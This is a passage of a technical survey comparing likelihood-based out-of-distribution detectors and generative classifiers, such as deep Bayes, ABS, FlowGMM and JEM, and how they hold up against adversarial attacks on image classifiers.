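| Raw likelihood | 0.095 | 0.089 | 0.626 |
| Background ratio | 0.930 | 0.994 | 0.755 |
| WAIC, five density models | 0.146 | 0.221 | 0.628 |
| Highest class probability | 0.910 | 0.734 | 0.634 |
| ODIN | 0.938 | 0.752 | 0.697 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.728 | 0.942 | 0.525 |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 0.946 | 0.857 | 0.695 |

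On the colour images, the ratio did only about as well as an ordinary classifier. The classifier's highest class probability, which needs no extra computation, reached 0.910, and the ensemble did slightly better than the ratio. The ratio did clearly better than both on Fashion-MNIST and DNA. It needs no labels, so it also applies to data for which nobody has trained a classifier.

Comparisons across papers are less reliable. Ren and colleagues measured 0.728 for the Mahalanobis detector on SVHN, with a standard error of 0.108, while Serrà and colleagues quote 0.991 from the paper that introduced the detector. By the higher figure, the classifier's features beat every corrected likelihood on this pair except the disputed result for WAIC. The gap is widest for similar images. Serrà and colleagues quote 0.933 on CIFAR-100 for a classifier with outlier exposure, while the best version of their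 own score, using Glow and JPEG2000, reached 0.757. The comparison is uneven because that classifier had both labels and examples of outliers, but it can learn from the labels which differences between images matter, which no background model or compressor can provide.

### Attackers who know the correction

Ren et al., Serrà et al. and Nalisnick et al. tested on ordinary image or DNA datasets, and none of them reports an attack on the corrected score. Choi et al. used FGSM to alter inputs so that an autoencoder's likelihood bound, the ELBO, increased, and found that the altered inputs could still be detected from the ELBO's KL term. They attribute this to the attack mainly improving the other term, the reconstruction. An adaptive attacker would include the KL term in the attack's objective.

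The background ratio looks no harder to attack than the plain PixelCNN threshold. Uesato and colleagues defeated that threshold by adding the log-likelihood to the attacker's objective, and an attacker could use the log-ratio instead. Both models in the ratio are PixelCNN++ networks, whose smooth output distributions provide useful gradients. A compressor has no gradient, but PixelDefend's purifier had no usable gradient either, and an attack broke it by estimating one from repeated trials.

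An attacker may be able to pass a two-sided test on single images without optimising anything. House numbers fail the test because their likelihood is too high, but *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* found that adding very faint random noise lowers it below that of photographs. With somewhat less noise, house numbers have the same average likelihood as photographs and still look like house numbers.

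## Classifiers that compare one likelihood per class

PixelDefend and the PixelCNN threshold each put a density model in front of an ordinary classifier, which remained as easy to fool as before. A generative classifier instead classifies with the density model itself. It models the distribution of images in each class, p(x|y), and labels a new image by Bayes' rule. If the classes are equally common, it picks the class under which the image is most likely. Suppose a model gives a photograph a log-likelihood of −7,000 nats as a cat, −7,005 as a dog, and far less as anything else. The probability of "cat" is then 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%.

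Two properties suggested that such a classifier would resist attack. First, it has to account for every pixel, so an attacker who wants a cat labelled as a dog should have to produce a plausible picture of a dog. With an ordinary classifier, which can ignore most of the image and rely on details that separate the classes, the attacker only has to change those details. Second, a generative classifier can use its likelihoods to reject inputs. If it accepts an image only when p(x|y) is high for the label it predicts, the image must resemble that class, and the label should be right unless the picture is ambiguous. This argument assumes that the model's densities are accurate and that adversarial images have low density, as Song and colleagues had proposed.

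### Deep Bayes and its rejection rules

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, tested this idea with variational autoencoders that include the label, much like M2. M2 classified new images with its encoder, but their "deep Bayes" classifiers use the likelihood itself. For each candidate label y, the encoder proposes a distribution over codes z, the program draws K = 10 codes from it, and the score is

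$$\log p(x,y) \approx \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p(x,z_k,y)}{q(z_k|x,y)}$$

Dividing by q corrects for the encoder's preference for some codes over others. The label with the highest score wins.

Li and colleagues compared several ways of connecting image, code and label. In their most robust design, GBZ, the code generates both the image and the label, so the label can affect the image only through the code. In GFZ, the code and the label generate the image together. DBX, a non-generative comparison, goes from image to code to label and never models p(x). They also trained a Bayesian neural network, an ordinary classifier that averages over random versions of itself.

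They added three rejection rules, each with a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean training images:

- reject the image if p(x) is low;
- reject it if p(x, y) is low for the predicted label y;
- reject it if the class probabilities differ too much from the usual ones for that label.

They knew that Nalisnick and colleagues had found high likelihoods for unfamiliar images. They therefore suggested also rejecting images whose likelihood is too high, but left this for later work.

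The main experiments used an oblivious attacker with full access to the classifier. The table gives percent accuracy under PGD, where ε is the maximum ℓ∞ perturbation for pixel values from 0 to 1. The colour images are the CIFAR-10 aeroplanes and frogs that every model classified correctly before the attack.

| Classifier | Digits, ε = 0.2 | Digits, ε = 0.3 | Planes and frogs, ε = 0.05 | Planes and frogs, ε = 0.1 |
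|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBZ (generative) | 57.4 | 32.5 | 83.9 | 67.4 |
| GFZ (generative) | 37.7 | 7.7 | 67.7 | 21.7 |
| DBX | 18.3 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| Bayesian neural network | 12.0 | 0.5 | 19.7 | 1.0 |

The generative classifiers did clearly better, although they were less accurate on clean colour images, at 89% for GBZ and 92% for GFZ compared with 97% for the Bayesian network. On digits at ε = 0.3, the rejection rule based on p(x) caught 84% of the successful attacks on GBZ and 91% on GFZ. On colour images at ε = 0.1, it caught only 14% on GBZ and 8% on GFZ, not much more than the 5% of clean images it flags by design.

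To check for the hidden gradients that had made PixelDefend look strong, Li and colleagues also tried SPSA and other attacks that don't use the classifier's gradients. These did worse than PGD (on digits at ε = 0.3, GBZ was 79% accurate under SPSA and 30% under PGD), so they concluded that hidden gradients were unlikely to explain the robustness. The gradients were evidently useful, but that doesn't show that PGD had found the worst images. Adding momentum to PGD reduced GBZ's accuracy on digits at ε = 0.2 from 57% to 27%.

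### An attacker who knows the rejection rules

In an appendix, Li and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that put a weight on evading the detector. Lowering the detection rate also raised the classifier's accuracy, so they concluded that the attack could not break both the classifier and the detector at once.

Their figures also support a less favourable reading. For a user, the important figure is the share of all images that the system both mislabels and accepts. The last column below shows this share, calculated for GBZ on digits at ε = 0.2 with the rule based on p(x, y).

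| λ | Accuracy (%) | Successful attacks caught (%) | Mislabelled and accepted (% of all images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5 | 90.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 44.6 | 69.9 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 71.2 | 22.4 | 22.3 |
| 10 | 90.5 | 11.5 | 8.4 |

Taking the detector into account nearly quadrupled the attacker's real success rate, from 6.0% to 22.3%. The paper prints the same two percentages for another model as in the λ = 1 row, which may be a copying error, but the rate had already almost tripled at λ = 0.1. An attacker who chose the best λ for each image could succeed more often than any single row shows.

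The detector did much worse on planes and frogs. Under the adaptive attack at ε = 0.1, GBZ was about 60% accurate, with a detection rate of around 6%. A related generative model, GBY, was about 30% accurate, with a detection rate of around 1%. More than a third of the images were therefore misclassified by GBZ without being detected, and more than two thirds by GBY. GBY's detector flagged these images less often than it flags clean ones. Changing λ made almost no difference, which led Li and colleagues to suspect that the attack kept finding the same "hole" in the model's density. They attributed the poor fit to the decoder, which measures errors pixel by pixel.

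The GFZ design and a similar one were less than 50% accurate on clean images from all ten CIFAR-10 classes. For the full dataset, Li and colleagues instead trained their models on features from VGG16, an ordinary classifier, and chose feature layers that gave about 90% accuracy. These combined models resisted attacks much better than VGG16 alone, but the attacker in this test again ignored the detector. Li and colleagues warned that an attacker might find a small change to an image that brings its features close to those of the wrong class. Because deep Bayes is complex and therefore particularly hard to evaluate, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) later used it to illustrate the advantage of simple attacks aimed at a defence's most important parts.

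### One autoencoder per digit

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, took the principle further with a method they call analysis by synthesis, or ABS. They trained ten separate variational autoencoders, one for each digit. To classify an image, each autoencoder looks for the code that best reproduces it:

$$\ell_y(x) = \max_z\left[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left\|G_y(z)-x\right\|_2^2 - \mathrm{KL}(z)\right] + \text{constant}$$

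Here G_y(z) is the image that the decoder for digit y produces from code z, and the KL term penalises unusual codes. The classifier chooses the digit with the highest score.

The encoder is a neural network that an attacker could fool, so Schott and colleagues used it only in training. At test time, ABS tries 8,000 random codes for each digit, takes the best one, and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent. They also added a small constant to each class's exponentiated score. If an image fits all ten digits badly, the constant dominates and the class probabilities become nearly equal. When they started from random noise and tried to raise the model's confidence in a chosen digit, ordinary and adversarially trained networks gave high confidence to unrecognisable images, but ABS didn't.

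Because the score depends on a distance, one can work out how far an image has to move before its label changes. Let r be the distance from the image x to its best reconstruction as the correct digit, and d the distance from x to the nearest image that any other digit's decoder can produce. If the attacker moves x by ε, the first distance is at most r + ε and the second at least d − ε. Leaving aside the KL terms, the label can't change as long as

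$$\epsilon < \frac{d-r}{2}$$

With r = 2 and d = 5, for example, no change shorter than 1.5 can fool the model. With the KL terms included, the researchers calculated an average guaranteed distance of 0.69 on the MNIST test set, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method with comparable accuracy. The guarantee depends on the search finding the smallest d, which they considered a safe assumption because the space of codes is small and smooth.

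They also attacked the model in many ways. The boundary attack starts from an image that the model already mislabels and moves it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. It uses only the model's decisions, so it can work even when gradients are hidden. The latent descent attack, which they designed for ABS, finds the most likely wrong digit, moves the image 1% of the way towards that digit's reconstruction, and repeats this until the label changes.

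Each entry in the next table gives the median size of the smallest successful change that any attack found, followed by the accuracy against attacks that stay within a fixed limit. The limits are a Euclidean distance of 1.5, a change of 0.3 to every pixel, and arbitrary changes to 12 pixels. "Binary" models first turn every pixel black or white.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Euclidean distance | Largest pixel change | Number of pixels |
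|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.1% | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| Binary convolutional network | 98.5% | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% | 11 / 38% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |

ABS was by far the most robust model for Euclidean distance, and many of the images that fooled it looked to people like something between two digits. Its accuracy fell to 8% against changes to every pixel. This is not very surprising, because ABS uses Euclidean distance to classify images, and changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves an image a Euclidean distance of 8.4. Binary ABS did much better against changes to every pixel, but so did the binary convolutional network, so much of the gain came from the rounding. Neither version of ABS was strong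 on all three measures. The adversarially trained network, which was trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, was the weakest of the five models when the attacker could change only a few pixels.

Schott and colleagues acknowledged that ABS may have had an unfair advantage, since its search over codes prevents an attacker from computing gradients. Their results also depend on the choice of attacks. The adversarially trained network would have looked far more robust in Euclidean distance without the boundary attack. The guaranteed distance for ABS partly addresses this concern because it doesn't depend on any attack, but it is much smaller than the distances the attacks needed. ABS also requires a long search for every image and every class, and a preliminary version was only 54% accurate on CIFAR-10.

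### What a label is worth in bits

Both favourable cases relied mainly on digits. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, asked why the approach works so much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and traced the difference to training by maximum likelihood. The cost of an image and its label together splits into two parts:

$$-\log p(x,y) = -\log p(x) - \log p(y|x)$$

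For a model that ignores the classes and gives each of C labels the same probability, the second part is log C, or 3.3 bits for ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image takes about 10,700 bits at 3.47 bits per dimension, so getting the class perfectly right instead of ignoring it reduces the total by 0.03%. Fetaya and colleagues point out that this also explains why other researchers had found that giving a generative model the labels hardly improved its likelihood. A confident mistake can add much more than 3.3 bits, but a model can avoid this by spreading its probability across the classes.

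The researchers trained versions of Glow with a separate latent Gaussian for each class. One version used the likelihood alone. Another added a classification loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{\log p(x|y)}{D} - \log p(y|x)$$

On CIFAR-10, where images have D = 3,072 dimensions, dividing the image term by D gives an error about the class 3,072 times the weight of an equal error about the image. A third version also kept the class information in a small part of the latent vector. The comparison was repeated with a PixelCNN++ to check that the problem wasn't specific to flows.

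| Model and data | Training | Accuracy (%) | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, MNIST | Likelihood alone | 96.9 | 0.95 |
| Glow, MNIST | With classification loss | 99.0 | 1.10 |
| Glow, MNIST | With separate class dimensions | 99.3 | 1.00 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | Likelihood alone | 56.8 | 3.47 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | With classification loss | 83.2 | 3.54 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | With separate class dimensions | 84.0 | 3.53 |
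| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 | Likelihood alone | 25.5 | 3.05 |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 | With classification loss | 85.8 | 3.34 |

On CIFAR-10, the classification loss made Glow much more accurate but worsened its log-likelihood by 0.07 bits per dimension, or about 215 bits per image. PixelCNN++'s log-likelihood worsened by about 890 bits per image. Using the label can improve the log-likelihood by at most 3.3 bits over ignoring it, so maximum likelihood strongly favors the less accurate version of both models. The Glow figures aren't exactly comparable with other published results because the images had extra channels of random noise.

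The same arithmetic shows why a rule that rejects an image when p(x, y) is low for the predicted label can miss a wrong label, even if the model strongly favors the right one. With ten labels, a model gives the right one a probability of 99.999% if the log-likelihood is only about 14 nats higher with that label than with each wrong one. (Fetaya and colleagues give this gap as about 6, which is correct in base-10 logarithms.) Log-likelihoods of images run into the thousands and vary between images by far more than 14 nats. When Fetaya and colleagues paired test images with the most likely wrong label, the likelihoods looked much the same as with the right one.

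### The boundary attack on digits and photographs

Fetaya and colleagues then attacked the two more accurate versions of Glow, paired with a detector that rejects images above a fixed number of bits per dimension. The threshold was 1.4 for MNIST, where it accepted every test image, and 4.0 for CIFAR-10, where it accepted only 78.6%. The attacker could move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.5 on MNIST and 33/255, or about 0.13, on CIFAR-10.

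They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which follows gradients, and the boundary attack. They added a penalty to the Carlini–Wagner attack for exceeding the detector's threshold. For the boundary attack, they treated everything the detector rejects as an extra class, "not an image". The boundary attack normally starts from random noise, which the detector easily recognises, so they started it from a real image of another class.

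The table gives the percentage of images for which the attack found a change within the budget that fooled the classifier and escaped detection. The first number is for the model with the classification loss, and the second for the model with separate class dimensions.

| Data and attack | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker targets the detector |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 0 / 1 | 17 / 14 |
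| MNIST, boundary attack | 43 / 36 | 0 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 0 / 0 | 6 / 3 |
| CIFAR-10, boundary attack | 67 / 72 | 100 / 100 |

On CIFAR-10, the modified boundary attack succeeded on every image. The adaptive Carlini–Wagner attack also fooled the classifier almost every time, but the detector caught nearly all the images it produced. Testing only that attack would have made the defence look good. Fetaya and colleagues note that Li and colleagues got similar results on planes and frogs with the Carlini–Wagner attack but did not try the boundary attack.

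On MNIST, the simpler version of the boundary attack found undetected errors for 43% and 36% of the digits, so such images exist within the budget even though the modified version found none. The modified version can only move through images that the detector accepts, beginning with its starting image, and on MNIST it apparently could not find such a path.

### Blended images and borrowed backgrounds

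To test this explanation, the researchers took pairs of real images from different classes and blended them in varying proportions:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_0$$

A blend of a cat and a lorry belongs to neither class, so a good model should give it a low likelihood. One test blended pairs of images that the model classified correctly and the detector accepted. For 1,487 MNIST pairs, the likelihood dropped partway between the two digits, and the detector accepted every blend for only 0.5% of the pairs. For 1,179 CIFAR-10 pairs, it accepted every blend, even though it rejects more than a fifth of real test photographs. On average, the model gave the blends slightly higher likelihoods than the original photographs.

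Reduced contrast could explain this. Averaging two unrelated images of equal variance halves the variance, and Nalisnick and colleagues had already found that models trained on CIFAR-10 give greyer images higher likelihoods. Whatever the cause, the modified boundary attack can move from one CIFAR-10 class to another without ever triggering the detector.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in many ways, so Fetaya and colleagues built a dataset to separate two of those differences. They replaced the black background of each MNIST digit with a grey version of a random CIFAR-10 photograph. The pixels that identify the digit are still there, but the likelihood now also depends on a complicated background that is unrelated to the label. Blurring the photographs simplifies the background.

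| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 | 1.10 |
| Digits on strongly blurred photographs | 99 | 1.67 |
| Digits on slightly blurred photographs | 99 | 3.30 |
| Digits on sharp photographs | 98 | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84 | 3.53 |

With sharp backgrounds, the model classified digits almost as well as before, but it again assigned blends of two images likelihoods as high as those of real images. Low accuracy therefore can't explain why the detector fails on CIFAR-10 blends. Fetaya and colleagues attribute the failure to the uncertainty that remains once the class is known, such as where a cat is and how it is posed. Knowing the label removes at most 3.3 bits of uncertainty in any of these datasets, but the amount left varies between them. The experiment supports this explanation for the blends, but they didn't report attacks on the new dataset.

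*Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) applied models related to diffusion to CIFAR-10 and obtained competitive likelihoods along with the best accuracy of any generative classifier until then. This weakens the case for an unavoidable trade-off between likelihood and accuracy. However, adversarial changes still fooled these classifiers, despite their better density models.

### A nearly perfect model that an attacker can fool on half its inputs

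Fetaya and colleagues also prove that even an almost perfect generative classifier can be easy to attack. Their example has two equally common classes in d dimensions. The unit ball contains all points within distance 1 of the origin, and the attacker may move an input by a distance of up to Δ.

- Inputs of class 0 fall in the unit ball with probability λ₁, and otherwise in the thin shell between radius 1 and 1 + Δ.
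- Inputs of class 1 fall in the unit ball with probability λ₂, and otherwise in a distant shell between radius 2 and 3.

Inputs are spread evenly within each region. The model's distribution for class 1 is exact. Its only simplification is to spread the probability for class 0 evenly over the whole ball of radius 1 + Δ.

Take d = 100, Δ = 0.1, λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.001. The ball of radius 1.1 is V = 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as large as the unit ball. The model therefore puts only 1/13,800 of class 0 in the unit ball, when the true share is 1/100. Within the unit ball, the true probability of class 0 is

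$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2} = \frac{0.01}{0.011} \approx 91\%$$

but the model's is

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda_2 V} = \frac{1}{1+13.8} \approx 7\%$$

So the model confidently gives the wrong label there. This barely affects its ordinary performance, because only 0.55% of all inputs fall in the unit ball. It is 99.5% accurate, compared with 99.95% for the best possible classifier. Its distribution q is also very close to the true distribution p in both directions:

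$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \tfrac12\left[\lambda_1\log(\lambda_1 V) + (1-\lambda_1)\log\frac{(1-\lambda_1)V}{V-1}\right] \approx 0.020 \text{ nats}$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \tfrac12\left[\frac1V\log\frac{1}{\lambda_1 V} + \left(1-\frac1V\right)\log\frac{1-1/V}{1-\lambda_1}\right] \approx 0.005 \text{ nats}$$

The factor of ½ appears because the model is wrong about only one of the two classes.

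Half of all inputs belong to class 0, and 99% of those lie in the thin shell, where the model classifies them correctly. Every point in that shell is within 0.1 of the unit ball, so an attacker can push it straight inwards into the ball. The true label is still most probably class 0, but the model now classifies the input as class 1. This attack works for 49.5% of all inputs. It also multiplies the model's density by 1 + λ₂V, or about 15, so a detector that rejects unlikely inputs would not reject the altered input.

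The example works because of how volume behaves in high dimensions. The model's confident mistakes occupy very little space, as one would expect of a good model, but nearly half of the data lies within 0.1 of that space. Adding dimensions makes the contrast sharper. With d = 1,000, λ₁ = 0.0001 and λ₂ = 0.00001, the larger of the two divergences falls to about 0.004 nats, and the attack still works on almost half of all inputs. Fetaya and colleagues show that for any positive limit on the divergences and any permitted movement Δ, such an example exists if the number of dimensions is high enough.

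A generative classifier is therefore not guaranteed to be robust just because its distribution is close to the true one, and a high likelihood on test data is even weaker evidence. But the proof covers only detectors that reject low likelihoods. In this example, a detector that also rejected the most likely 0.55% of inputs would catch every attack, because all the attacks end in the unit ball.

The proof also doesn't show that generative classifiers must fail on real data. The researchers chose a distribution with a small, dense core right next to half of the inputs, and they point out that the weakness depends on this geometry. Images of digits may not have this geometry. The researchers describe the model of Schott and colleagues as evidence that a generative classifier can be very robust in practice, though only on MNIST. That model's guarantee is compatible with the proof because it is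 based on measured distances between a particular image and what each decoder can produce, and doesn't assume that a good overall fit makes every image safe.

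## Flows and energy-based models with one joint density for inputs and labels

Fetaya and colleagues' classifiers lost accuracy under maximum likelihood because a label accounts for so few of an image's bits. A network can also represent the joint density of images and labels as p(x)p(y|x). The factor p(y|x) is an ordinary classifier, and the designer can set its weight in the loss. Such a network could label an input, reject it if p(x) is low, and learn from unlabeled images.

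### A linear classifier on top of a flow

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, built a network of this kind from a flow. They were the same five researchers who had reported the SVHN reversal a few months earlier. A Glow model f turns the image x into a latent vector z, and a linear classifier with weights β predicts the label from z. One pass through the network gives both the exact density and the class probabilities. The training objective is

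$$\sum_n \left[\log p(y_n|f(x_n);\beta) + \lambda \log p(x_n)\right]$$

With λ = 1 this is the joint log-likelihood, in which the image term is much larger than the label term. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore set λ to a small multiple of 1/D, where D is the number of input values. At λ = 1/D, the image term has the same weight as in the combined loss that Fetaya and colleagues used. The table shows how λ affects classification error and bits per dimension.

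| λ × D | MNIST error (%) | MNIST bits per dimension | SVHN error (%) | SVHN bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 81.80 | 4.26 | 15.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.73 | 1.83 | – | – |
| 0.1 | – | – | 4.86 | 3.35 |
| 1 | 2.22 | 1.26 | 5.23 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 4.01 | 1.25 | 7.27 | 2.23 |

On MNIST, even the smallest weight produced a usable density with almost no loss of accuracy. Making the weight a thousand times larger improved the density by another 0.58 bits per dimension but raised the error more than fivefold. The researchers also interpret a small λ as a penalty on large derivatives, because it weakens the volume term, which rewards sensitivity to small changes.

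Nalisnick and colleagues reject an input if its density is below the lowest density of any training image, minus an optional margin. For a rejected input, the system returns the overall class frequencies instead of a prediction. The MNIST model apparently rejected nearly all NotMNIST letters, since its outputs for them had an average entropy of 2.300 nats, compared with 2.303 for a uniform guess. But in both image tests, the model was trained on the dataset that makes the other easier to reject, MNIST rather than NotMNIST and SVHN rather than CIFAR-10. The paper acknowledges that the rule could fail if unfamiliar inputs receive high likelihoods.

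The hybrid also worked on a large dataset of flight delays with eight attributes per flight. After training on five million flights, its typical prediction error was slightly worse than the best published figure (40.46 against 38.38), but its negative log-likelihood was much better (5.07 against 6.91). It assigned lower densities to the test flights than to the training flights, and the two distributions were known to differ slightly.

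For an unlabelled image, summing the joint density over all labels leaves only p(x), which doesn't contain β. Unlabelled images can therefore improve the features z, but their likelihood doesn't favour one boundary of the linear classifier over another. Nalisnick and colleagues added two losses that train the classifier on unlabelled images. Entropy minimisation rewards confident predictions, and virtual adversarial training (VAT) penalises predictions that change when an image is altered slightly in the direction that affects them most. With 1,000 MNIST labels, the unlabelled images reduced the error from 6.61% to 0.99%, close to the 0.73% with all labels. The paper gives no result for the likelihood without these two losses, so it is unclear how much the density contributed.

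### One latent Gaussian per class

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Normalizing Flows*, connected the density to the labels more directly. Their model, FlowGMM, replaces the flow's single latent Gaussian with a mixture of C Gaussians, one for each class:

$$p(x|y=k) = \mathcal{N}(f(x);\mu_k, I)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

With equally common classes, training maximises

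$$\sum_{\text{labelled}} \log \frac{p(x|y)}{C} + \sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \log \frac1C\sum_{k=1}^{C} p(x|y=k)$$

The labelled term pulls each image towards the centre μ of its own class, while the unlabelled term penalises only images far from every centre. The determinant cancels in Bayes' rule, so the classifier picks the class with the nearest centre. Its boundaries lie halfway between centres, where the mixture has little density, so training on unlabelled images pushes the boundaries into gaps in the data. On MNIST, a model trained only on 1,000 labelled images placed 1,089 of the unlabelled images within a distance of 5 from a boundary. That number fell to 143 when training also used the unlabelled images and an extra loss described below.

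Izmailov and colleagues draw the class centres at random from a standard Gaussian and keep them fixed. A typical point from one class then has an expected squared distance of D from its own centre and 3D from any other, so its log-density is D nats higher under the right class, or 3,072 nats for CIFAR-10. Because the model can't bring the centres together, ignoring the labels lowers the log-likelihood by far more than the 3.3 bits that limited Fetaya and colleagues' classifiers. This may be why FlowGMM reached 88.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with all the labels, while Fetaya and colleagues' Glow reached 56.8% with likelihood alone, although the two models also differed in other ways.

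Such distant centres push nearly every predicted probability close to 0 or 1. Izmailov and colleagues corrected this by fitting one variance, shared by all classes, to validation data. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.108 to 0.038.

They also tested a consistency loss, which uses two randomly shifted or flipped copies of an image, x′ and x″. The model predicts a label y″ from x″, and −log p(x′|y″) is added to the training loss. This encourages the flow to map both copies to the same Gaussian. The Π-model, a discriminative method, penalises differences between a classifier's predictions for two such copies. The table gives accuracy in percent.

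| Method | MNIST, 1,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1+M2 autoencoder | 97.60 | 63.98 | – |
| Flow with linear classifier | 99.0 | – | – |
| FlowGMM, labelled images only | 97.36 | 78.26 | 73.13 |
| FlowGMM with unlabelled images | 98.94 | 82.42 | 78.24 |
| FlowGMM with consistency loss | 99.0 | 86.44 | 80.9 |
| Π-model | – | 94.57 | 87.64 |

Two of the FlowGMM rows compare training with and without the likelihood of unlabelled images, a comparison that was missing for M2 and the linear hybrid. This likelihood alone raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on MNIST, 4.2 on SVHN and 5.1 on CIFAR-10. The consistency loss added another 4.0 points on SVHN and 2.7 on CIFAR-10. With 100 MNIST labels, the full method reached 98.2%, compared with 96.67% for the stacked autoencoder. Izmailov and colleagues attribute much of the gap between FlowGMM and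 the Π-model to architecture, since a flow has to be invertible, unlike an ordinary classifier.

Giving each class its own Gaussian in the latent space did not make the likelihood a reliable detector of out-of-distribution inputs. A FlowGMM trained on Fashion-MNIST gave higher likelihoods to MNIST digits than to clothing. It assigned about 75% of the digits to the Gaussian for sandals, the class with the most black pixels.

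### Few labels for text and particle physics

FlowGMM did better against its competitors on text and tabular data than on images. For text, Izmailov and colleagues ran news articles and questions from Yahoo Answers through BERT, a language model that turns each text into 768 numbers. They also used two datasets of particle-physics measurements, Hepmass and Miniboone. The next table gives accuracy in percent, with the best result among the competing methods in each category.

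| Data | Labels | Best method using labels only | Best other semi-supervised method | FlowGMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 200 | 78.9 | 80.6 | 84.8 |
| Yahoo Answers | 800 | 55.6 | 56.6 | 57.4 |
| Hepmass | 20 | 84.9 | 87.9 | 88.8 |
| Miniboone | 20 | 77.7 | 78.8 | 80.6 |

The paper suggests that consistency methods lose their advantage here because nobody knows which changes to a row of measurements preserve its class. A flipped photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but tabular data has no obvious equivalent of flipping. The Π-model had to rely on dropout instead, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

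FlowGMM's lead was small on three of the four datasets, and each figure is the best of three runs. Izmailov and colleagues also tuned every method on 5,000 labelled validation examples. The physics data had only 20 training labels, and someone with so few labels couldn't have tuned the methods this way.

### The density inside an ordinary classifier

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, avoided the invertibility requirement by using the outputs of an ordinary classifier as a density. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, f(x)[y] for each class, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

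$$p(y|x) = \frac{\exp f(x)[y]}{\sum_{y'}\exp f(x)[y']}$$

The joint energy-based model (JEM) uses the same logits to define a joint density:

$$p(x,y) = \frac{\exp f(x)[y]}{Z}$$

The constant Z is the sum over classes and integral over all images that makes the total probability 1. Summing over the classes gives

$$\log p(x) = F(x) - \log Z, \qquad F(x) = \log\sum_y \exp f(x)[y]$$

Dividing p(x,y) by p(x) cancels Z and restores the softmax formula, so the classifier itself is unchanged.

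Logits of 4, 2 and 0, for example, give class probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Logits of 14, 12 and 10 give the same probabilities, but F is higher by 10, so the density is about 22,000 times higher. This shared offset doesn't affect the ordinary training loss, and JEM uses it to represent p(x). Nobody can compute Z for images, so JEM's likelihoods can't be reported in bits per dimension. A detector can still rank images by density without Z, because Z is the same for every image.

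### Training by sampling

JEM's objective is log p(y|x) + log p(x). The label term is the usual classification loss. Differentiating the density term with respect to the network's parameters θ gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log p(x) = \nabla_\theta F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\left[\nabla_\theta F(x')\right]$$

The second part comes from log Z and is an average over images x′ drawn from the model. Training therefore raises F on real images and lowers it on the model's samples until the two are hard to tell apart.

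To draw samples, Grathwohl and colleagues used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves an image uphill on F and adds noise:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \frac{\alpha}{2}\nabla_x F(x_i) + \text{noise}$$

Each training iteration runs 20 sampling steps. Most chains start from a buffer of 10,000 earlier samples, and the other 5% start from random noise. One sampling step takes about as much computation as an iteration of ordinary classifier training, so training is many times slower.

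A correct sampler would need noise with variance α and a step size that shrinks over time. With α = 2, the standard deviation should be about 1.41, but JEM used 0.01 because that much noise would have overwhelmed the gradient. The procedure is therefore closer to plain gradient ascent than to sampling from p(x), and JEM's density isn't a true maximum-likelihood fit. One symptom was that on CIFAR-10, recently started chains almost always looked like frogs and old chains like cars.

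Training was also unstable. Occasionally a sample with an unusually low F produced a gradient orders of magnitude larger than the others, and the model diverged. Clipping gradients and discarding such samples either failed to help or made the model worse. Grathwohl and colleagues usually restarted from a saved copy of the model with a different random seed, and late in training they doubled the number of sampling steps to 40.

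The resulting classifier was 92.9% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.6% for the same network trained without the density term. Training on log p(x|y) instead, as earlier energy-based models had done, gave 30.1%.

JEM did not benefit from unlabelled images in the same way as FlowGMM. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the ordinary network reached 78.0% and JEM 74.9%. Adding the remaining images without labels improved JEM's calibration but not its accuracy, which surprised the researchers. The shared offset suggests a reason. Any density can go with any set of class probabilities, because the network only has to output

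$$f(x)[y] = \log p(y|x) + \log p(x) + \text{constant}$$

JEM can therefore fit the unlabelled images better by changing the offset, without changing its class predictions. The linear hybrid can do something similar, but FlowGMM uses the same distances to fit the images and to predict classes.

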